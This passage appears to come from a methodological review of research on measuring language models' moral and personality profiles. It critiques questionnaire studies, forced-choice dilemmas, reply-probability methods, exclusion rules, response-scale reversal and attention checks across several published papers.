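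Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 model configurations and had judges from two model families read them. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. They gave the same label to 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply contained a decision at all. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the two courses of action changed no decisions in 2,257 comparisons.

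Huang also read 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' labels. When Huang and a judge both found a decision in a reply, they disagreed about its direction only once. They disagreed more often about whether the model had decided, with agreement of 88% for one judge and 78% for the other. Turning free text into a choice is therefore quite reliable when the model has made one. Hedged replies are harder to classify, and they matter most to anyone asking whether the model takes sides.

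Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions correlated with the model's graded ratings at a median of 0.87. They correlated just as strongly with the yes-or-no answers once Huang had averaged those over both wordings. This is good evidence that a demand to decide doesn't produce arbitrary answers, because the ratings allow the model to give both courses the same number. But a correlation only shows that the methods rank the dilemmas in a similar order. It could be just as high if the demand for a decision made every model somewhat more willing to sacrifice one person for others.

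The models still had to decide between two courses of action, so the 97.5% doesn't show how often they would have taken a side without being asked to. On some dilemmas, a model's ratings hardly favoured either course. On a scale from −1 to +1, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a graded stance of −0.02 on one dilemma and +0.04 on another. If a prompt makes a model choose in such a case, the answer may reflect a real preference but make it look stronger than it is.

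Some models will judge a dilemma but not express the judgement as a number. Huang's rating prompts required a number, and the software flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to rate it on a numerical scale, most often when the dilemma was about assisted suicide. A study that recorded only numbers would have lost these replies. Letting such a model answer in words could recover answers without pressing it harder to take a side.

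### Questionnaire answers and replies to realistic questions

Neither Huang nor Röttger and colleagues examined ordinary conversation, where users ask for help without demanding a verdict. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, came closer by comparing models' questionnaire answers with the probability that the same models gave to value-laden replies to realistic questions. The eight open-weight models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, had between 4 and 235 billion parameters.

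For the questionnaire profiles, the models completed the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory. The values questionnaire measures ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism, and the inventory measures five personality traits. Neither measures moral foundations, but both use the same kind of Likert scale. The researchers presented each scale in both directions and averaged the results.

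The other profiles came from Value Portrait, a set of 104 questions taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. A group of 681 people filled in the short questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if people's scores on that value had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings of the reply.

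Song and colleagues asked each model to respond naturally to a question, then computed the probability that it would produce each of the five fixed replies word for word. Suppose that $N$ questions have at least one reply tagged for value $v$, and that question $q$ has $n_q$ such replies, $a_{q1}$ to $a_{qn_q}$. The model's score for the value is then

$$\bar{\ell}_v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \left( \frac{1}{n_q} \sum_{i=1}^{n_q} \log P(a_{qi} \mid q) \right).$$

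They averaged the log probabilities of the tagged replies to each question, then averaged those results across questions. They ranked the ten values by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the questionnaire.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Values: 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Values: reply probabilities and 40-item questionnaire | 0.31 |
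| Values: reply probabilities and 21-item questionnaire | 0.28 |
| Traits: 44-item and 10-item questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Traits: reply probabilities and 44-item questionnaire | 0.26 |
| Traits: reply probabilities and 10-item questionnaire | 0.11 |

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between models. With the 40-item questionnaire, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. The trait figures are especially noisy because each one compares two rankings of only five traits. The agreement between questionnaires is a high benchmark, since the short version of a questionnaire closely resembles the long one.

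Song and colleagues think that part of the gap arises because a questionnaire item reveals what it measures. A model that recognises an item about agreeableness can answer as an agreeable assistant should, even if it behaves differently elsewhere. When they showed the models an item and a definition and asked whether the two matched, the models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy for the questionnaires, but only 0.09 for the realistic questions and replies.

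To test this, the researchers rewrote 84 items to make it less obvious what they measured. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say." In the 44-item personality inventory, the trait an item measured accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewriting and 24% after. For the 40-item values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed the drop, and it was not statistically significant. Agreement between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities also rose after the rewriting. The effect looks real for personality items, but the evidence for values is weaker.

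If this carries over to moral questionnaires, consistent answers to the MFQ-30 might partly reflect the model's ability to recognise questions about care or loyalty. Removing the forced-choice prompt would also not be enough, because an item that asks how much you value compassion invites a particular answer even when the model is free to decline.

Instructions to play a character widened the gap. When Song and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as, for example, an older person or a left-wing person, the models' answers to the 40-item questionnaire changed in ways that resembled real differences between groups in a European survey. The average similarity was 0.60 for the questionnaire answers and −0.03 for the reply probabilities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A researcher who checked such characters only with a questionnaire would have greatly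 overestimated how well the models' other replies matched those group differences.

### What the probability of a reply measures

With this method, the model doesn't have to choose an option, take a side or describe itself, so the result can't be an opinion manufactured by such a demand. The method also avoids having a judge decide which values a free-text reply expresses, a step the researchers consider very prone to error.

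However, the probability of a complete reply also depends on its tone, word choice and length, not only on the values it expresses. Longer replies tend to score lower, just as long answer options do, so if the replies tagged for benevolence happened to be longer than those tagged for power, benevolence would rank lower for that reason alone. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per token and still found a significant gap between the two kinds of profile, so length can't be the whole explanation.

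Dividing by length doesn't make scores comparable across questions, though. The score for each value comes from a different set of questions, and some questions have more predictable replies than others. A value that appears mostly in replies to easy factual requests could outrank one that appears mostly in replies to family disputes, even if the model showed no preference between the five replies to any single question. Subtracting the average log probability of the five replies to each question would remove this problem and give a better measure of the model's preferences.

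Noise could also account for part of the low agreement. Under the standard formula for measurement error, the correlation that a researcher observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.74 and the reply probabilities had one of 0.20, two profiles that matched perfectly would still correlate at only 0.38. The value 0.20 is only an illustration, and the formula is approximate for rank correlations. But there is some reason to suspect low reliability. Knowing which value a reply expressed accounted for no more of the variation in its probability than random labels would have done. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack stable dispositions. It could equally mean that style and topic drown out whatever dispositions they have.

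Instruction tuning raised and lowered the scores for mostly the same values in different pairs of base and tuned models, so the scores are not pure noise. These changes were almost unrelated to the changes in the questionnaire answers. This is probably the study's best evidence that the two methods respond to different things, although tuning also changes a model's style, which affects the probability of every reply.

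The human comparison supports the paper's title less firmly than it seems to. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies clearly contain information about values. But people rated the replies, which the models did not do. Nobody measured how likely each person was to write a given reply, and someone who values benevolence may still write in a style quite unlike the benevolent reply on the list. Having the models rate the same replies would make the comparison fairer and show how much of the gap comes from the change of task.

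Finally, the five replies may not include anything the model would normally write. To check, Song and colleagues sampled ten replies from the model for each question and ranked them with the five fixed ones by probability. The best fixed reply had an average rank of 5.7 out of 15. If the fixed replies had been as probable as the model's own, the best would have ranked about 2.7 on average. Even the best fixed reply is therefore plausible but somewhat untypical of the model. Song and colleagues describe their measure as lying between a questionnaire and free generation, which seems right. It shows to which of several prepared replies a model assigns the highest probability, but not what the model would say if a user simply asked it a moral question.

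## What published moral questionnaire studies did with the answers

Published studies of models' moral profiles differ in how they present the items, how they read the answers, and what they do when a model gives none. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ-30 and 68 vignettes, each a one-sentence description of a moral violation such as copying in an exam. The table compares their choices with those of three studies discussed earlier.

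| Study | Presentation | Extraction | Repeats | Order | Invalid replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nunes and colleagues | MFQ-30 and vignettes in one conversation | pattern search in a printed list of numbers | 100 for each order of the two instruments | items shuffled, instruments in both orders | whole response dropped |
| Costa and colleagues | one MFQ-30 item per query | digit at the start of the reply | 10 | fixed scale | asked again, then persona dropped |
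| *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | one vignette per query | token probabilities or printed digits, depending on the model | 1 or 10 | fixed scale | no rule described |
| Andersen and Dichas | one MFQ-30 item per query, in Norwegian | digit probabilities | 1 | scale in both directions | cannot occur; attention check instead |

The oldest well-known study of this kind, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* by Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), gave the MFQ-30 to GPT-3 and PaLM and compared their scores with those of American samples. According to Nunes and colleagues, the paper mentions the questionnaire's two attention items in an appendix but reports no results for them.

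Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used the questionnaire in six languages and averaged the scores over several prompt wordings. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording but hides how much the wordings differed, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between, say, the Hindi and English profiles is larger than the gap between two English prompts. The researchers treat this analysis as a supplementary diagnostic. The figure and the language-by-language description still come from an earlier set of languages, according to a note in the paper, so it is best not to cite those profiles until a corrected version appears.

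### Changing the response scale

Some studies change the response scale. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut every moral questionnaire they used to two answers, "Disagree" and "Agree". They told 12 models that a person, or the model itself, had endorsed or rejected all the items for one moral value, and then gave the models the Political Compass Test with its usual four answers. They did not use the moral questionnaires to measure the models' moral views.

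With only two possible answers, someone who slightly agrees with all six authority items looks the same as someone who strongly agrees, although their totals on the 0 to 5 scale would be 18 and 30. The reported effects also compare two extremes. Endorsing authority instead of rejecting it moved the models by an average of 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end of the test's social scale, which runs from −10 to 10. A person with ordinary views would fall between those extremes, so the figure is a poor guide to how much a realistic difference in moral outlook would matter.

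In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas from earlier studies of Iranian bilinguals, keeping the original answer formats. Some dilemmas asked for a yes or no, one offered three courses of action, and six asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The models favoured the better overall outcome in some dilemmas and the moral rule in others, which the researchers attribute to features of the scenario. But the answer format also varied, so it may account for some of the difference. Using the same format for every dilemma would help separate the effects of format and scenario.

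### Dropping invalid answers

Nunes and colleagues began with four models and reported results for two. They dropped Llama 2 because it tended to repeat each item before answering it, which made the conversation too long for the model. They also dropped Gemini Pro because only three of its outputs were usable. It returned the wrong number of answers in 129 of 200 runs for the second part of the MFQ-30 and in 166 of 200 for the vignettes.

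Both models failed to produce a long list of bare numbers, a task that has little to do with morality. Asking one question at a time might well have kept them in the study. Costa and colleagues obtained ratings from Llama and Gemini models that way, although those models were newer.

The exclusion rule was also strict. The two instruments contain 100 questions in total, counting the attention items, and one missing or out-of-range answer was enough to discard the whole response. Suppose each answer independently had a 1% chance of being unusable. The share of complete responses would be

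$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so a study would discard 63% of the responses even though 99% of the answers were fine. Scoring each item separately would lose only 1% of the answers.

Excluding responses can also unbalance a design. Exclusions removed 41 of Claude 2.1's 100 responses when the vignettes came first, but only one when the questionnaire did, so 63% of the remaining 158 responses came from the questionnaire-first order. This imbalance matters if order affects the answers, and order did affect how consistently GPT-4 answered the questionnaire. The researchers checked each order separately, and their main conclusion held in both.

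The number of exclusions for GPT-4 is unclear. The paper's text reports 18, including seven for failing an attention item, but its table of valid responses implies 11, possibly because the table still includes those seven.

Losing a single item can also change a foundation score. In the earlier example, a model answered the six care items with 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 2, averaging 4.0. If the model refused the last item and the researcher averaged the rest, its care score would rise to 4.4. Models are probably more likely to refuse contentious items, such as the one about killing, so the missing answers are unlikely to be random.

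### Asking again

Repeating a prompt until the model gives a rating produces, on average, the same score as dropping the invalid replies. Suppose a model declines to rate an item in 60% of its replies, answers 0 in 20% and answers 4 in 20%. Dropping the refusals from 100 replies leaves about 40 ratings with an average of about 2. Repeating the prompt until there are 100 ratings takes about 250 queries and also gives an average of about 2. The second dataset has no gaps and a smaller standard error, but it still describes only the 40% of replies in which the model gives a rating.

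Changing the prompt or the parsing rule between attempts can also affect the ratings. When Costa and colleagues repeated failed queries, they also accepted ratings that came later in the reply, often after a sentence beginning "As a ...". Such a rating may depend on what the model has just written. This hardly matters for most models, because they had few failures. GPT-4.1 failed on four queries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37. But Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 1,924, about 6% of the 30,000 queries in its main run.

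Most failures were specific to one model and one question, but some of the 100 characters the models played led to repeated failures. Two of them, a researcher who studies moose and a designer of language courses, accounted for 90 of GPT-4o mini's 202 failures. Costa and colleagues found no obvious reason in the characters' descriptions. They left out characters with missing ratings, which could affect their measure of "moral susceptibility", the amount by which a model's ratings vary between characters. Comparing all the models only on characters for which every model gave all the ratings would remove this problem but make the sample smaller.

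Researchers can keep most of the benefit of asking again after a failed attempt if they also report how often first attempts failed for each model and item. Readers could then see whether a score is based on nearly all of a model's replies or only a small share.

### Treating repeated runs as respondents

Nunes and colleagues treated each valid run as if it came from a different person, while acknowledging that the analogy isn't perfect. They then applied two statistics designed for groups of people. The first was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently respondents answer a set of $k$ items:

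$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If people who rate one care item highly also tend to rate the others highly, the totals vary widely and alpha is high. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0.

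| Average alpha | MFQ-30 | Vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Human samples | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Among people, alpha reflects lasting differences in outlook. Repeated runs of one model have no such differences, only random variation from sampling and from the shuffled items. A model with completely steady values, whose ratings varied a little at random, would have an alpha near 0. A high alpha could arise because the questions shared a conversation, so that a few high early ratings made later high ratings more likely. GPT-4's alpha of 0.81 and Claude's of 0.46 are therefore not good evidence of whether either model has a coherent moral outlook.

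The same difficulty affects the study's main conclusion. The researchers used each run's questionnaire scores to predict its ratings of the vignettes. The scores explained 17% to 38% of the variation in people's ratings, but mostly less than 8% in the models'. The paper calls this hypocrisy, meaning a conflict between professed values and judgements of particular cases.

A model that rates fairness as extremely relevant in every run and condemns every case of cheating is coherent, yet its questionnaire scores would predict nothing because they never vary. The low figures show that random fluctuations on one instrument are unrelated to fluctuations on the other. A test of hypocrisy would need to compare many models to see whether those with higher average fairness scores also judge cheating more harshly.

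### The Norwegian study

Andersen and Dichas provide the clearest evidence of how extraction affects MFQ-30 scores, because they varied the format and checked whether the models were responding to the questions. They tested Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two models specialised in Norwegian, NorMistral-7B and NorMistral-11B. Their human data came from 1,282 web panel members who answered in 2021. Highly educated adults were slightly overrepresented.

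One study first asked the models for a number and searched each reply for it. The NorMistral models wrote Norwegian prose instead, and Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated one digit, so the study switched to an expected score, calculated from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 after the word "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:"). Without that word, NorMistral-7B gave "1" to almost every item. This may be a default, because "1" has the lowest token ID of the six digits in the model's vocabulary.

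The switch to digit probabilities also changed how the researchers could exclude models. Under the original rule, NorMistral would have been excluded for invalid replies, much as Gemini Pro was. Digit probabilities give every model a score on every item, so the researchers needed another way to detect models that weren't answering the questions.

They used the two attention items for this. The probability that a model passes is

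$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{math} \le 3)\,P(\text{good} \ge 4),$$

where "math" and "good" are its answers to the items about being good at math and about doing good. A model that gives all six digits the same probability passes 25% of the time. The exact threshold of 92.2% makes no difference, because no model scored between 37.2% and 93.8% in any of the one-item-per-query conditions. Gemma 4 and both Qwen3 models passed with the scale in its usual direction.

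To measure how close a model was to the Norwegian average, the study used the squared Mahalanobis distance. If $\mathbf{x}$ contains the model's five foundation scores, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the human averages, and $\Sigma$ the human variances and covariances, then

$$d^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences that are common among people. For example, people who score high on care tend to score high on fairness, so a model that scores high on both is less unusual than one that scores high on care and low on fairness. With five scores, the squared distance of human respondents from the human mean averages 5.

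| Model | Usual scale | Reversed scale | Average of the two profiles | Average profile with Norwegian persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | failed check | – | 1.81 |

Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance, roughly halved two models' distance from the average, after the researchers had converted the answers back. If human scores are roughly normally distributed, Gemma 4 went from being further from the average than about 63% of Norwegians to being further than only about 27%, on the same questions. Whether a paper described Gemma as slightly unusual or fairly typical would have depended on the direction of the scale it used.

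These figures can also be used to calculate how far the profile moved. The squared distance between two profiles is four times the gap between their average $d^2$ and the $d^2$ of the averaged profile. For Gemma, the average of 5.42 and 2.80 is 4.11, and the averaged profile has a $d^2$ of 3.65, so the squared distance between its two profiles was about 1.8. Qwen3-14B's was about the same. Reversing the scale moved Gemma's profile nearly as far as the gap that remained between Gemma and the Norwegian average under the persona.

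Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 99% to 30% on the reversed scale. Andersen and Dichas take this as a sign that the model attends to the digits rather than their meanings. But a model that ignored the new labels completely would have kept giving low digits for the math item and high digits for the other, and would have failed nearly every time. A rate of 30% is closer to what evenly spread answers would give. The model may have adjusted to the new labels on only one item, which separate pass rates for each item would show.

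### Why flat answers look human

The three models that failed the check had foundation scores close to the human averages. Andersen and Dichas explain that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered with the midpoint, "typically '5'", and that the NorMistral models wrote prose that the parser rejected. Neither explanation quite fits the scores. The midpoint of a 1-to-6 scale is 3.5, and a model that always answered 5 would score 30 on each foundation, well above the human averages of 20.0 to 27.0. Parser failures don't affect scores calculated from digit probabilities.

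A more likely explanation is that the expected score averages over all six digits. If a model spreads its probability fairly evenly across them, every item scores about 3.5 and every foundation about 21. Norwegians average 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity, so three of the five scores fall within about a point of the human averages. Care and fairness come out about six points too low, which is still within two standard deviations of the human averages.

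The distance can also be small for such profiles. Based on the published averages, spreads and correlations, a model that scored 21 on every foundation would have a squared distance of about 3.8, less than Gemma's 5.42 on the usual scale. A model that answered 4 to every question would score 24 on every foundation and have a squared distance of about 2.0, about the same as Gemma's with the Norwegian persona, even though the attention check would reject its answers.

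Andersen and Dichas tried to steer Gemma's answers by adding a pattern, derived from contrasting sentences about loyalty and betrayal, to its internal activations. Pushing the model towards betrayal should have lowered its loyalty score, but the score rose by 1.0. The disruption flattened the model's profile and brought its squared distance from the human profile down from 5.42 to 1.87.

Flat answers could also affect comparisons with political groups. Nunes and colleagues report that *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found GPT-3's answers resembled those of conservatives. In the American data behind moral foundations theory, conservatives value the five foundations more equally than liberals do, so a model with a flat profile would tend to look conservative whatever its answers meant. Without results for the attention items, it is hard to rule out that flat answers explain the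 resemblance.

The check is limited, since two easy items can't show that a model responds sensibly to the other 30, but another part of the study gives it some support. The researchers told each model to answer as someone devoted to care and fairness, and then as someone devoted to loyalty, authority and tradition. They added up how far the two groups of foundations moved in the expected directions. The total was between 20.0 and 32.6 points for the models that had passed, but only 1.8 for NorMistral-7B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. NorMistral-11B moved by about 11.5 points despite failing the check, so it was evidently responding to something in the prompt.

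### How far the Norwegian results extend

The Norwegian persona describes an adult who belongs to a web panel and lives in a Nordic welfare state. It brought all three passing models closer to the human average and raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%. Andersen and Dichas stress that the persona contains no scores or answer frequencies, but it tells the model to hold a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians. That instruction alone may draw answers towards the middle of the scale, where even a uniform profile comes close to the human average. The researchers also wrote a persona that mentions Norway but not moderation, which would be a better test, but their headline distances come from the version that mentions moderation.

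The paper lists several limits. The persona was tested only against the sample it was written to describe. The scores also depend on the wording of the answer prefix, so other studies can't compare their distances directly with these. Averaging the two scale directions gives the right centre only if the bias is equally strong in both, and the data don't show that it is. All the models were small and ran on one computer in one numerical format. These limits don't weaken the finding that reversing the scale changed the results, but the size of the change may be quite different in a large commercial model.

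### Stability over repeats and stability over formats

Repeating a question many times may not reveal the effects seen in the Norwegian data. With digit probabilities, the same prompt gives the same scores on every run, at least on the same software and hardware. Gemma's scores were therefore identical across repeats, but its profile shifted when the scale changed direction.

Costa and colleagues use "moral robustness" to mean how stable a model's ratings are when the same question is repeated. They asked each question ten times in the same format, and the typical spread in a model's ratings ranged from about 0.01 scale points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and the Grok models. Differences between the companies that made the models explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and the researchers plausibly suggest that training after the initial text-prediction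 stage is responsible. The result doesn't show whether Claude's ratings would hold if the scale were reversed.

High stability doesn't show that a model is answering the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 out of 5 on care, loyalty and authority when it wasn't playing a character, with a standard error of zero. The average care score across all 15 models was 4.11. A score of 2 means "slightly relevant" on one part of the questionnaire and "slightly disagree" on the other, so the model's scores may reflect a default answer rather than an unusual moral view. They could also come from a small number of usable replies. The study used only the 30 scored items, so it has no attention check to help decide between these explanations. The model did change its ratings when it played different characters, which suggests it could respond to the questions in that setting.

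The two kinds of stability also call for different uses of a fixed number of queries. If a researcher uses $F$ formats and asks each one $n$ times, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{Fn},$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance between formats and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between repeats in the same format. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.1. Asking ten times in one format gives a variance of 0.91, while asking once in each of ten formats gives 0.10. Both designs use ten queries, but the second gives an average with about a third of the standard error.

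The formula treats the formats as a random sample of all reasonable ones, which is only approximately true of a few prompts that one team wrote. The first design would also look more precise than it is, because a researcher using a single format would see only the variation between repeats and report a variance of 0.01.
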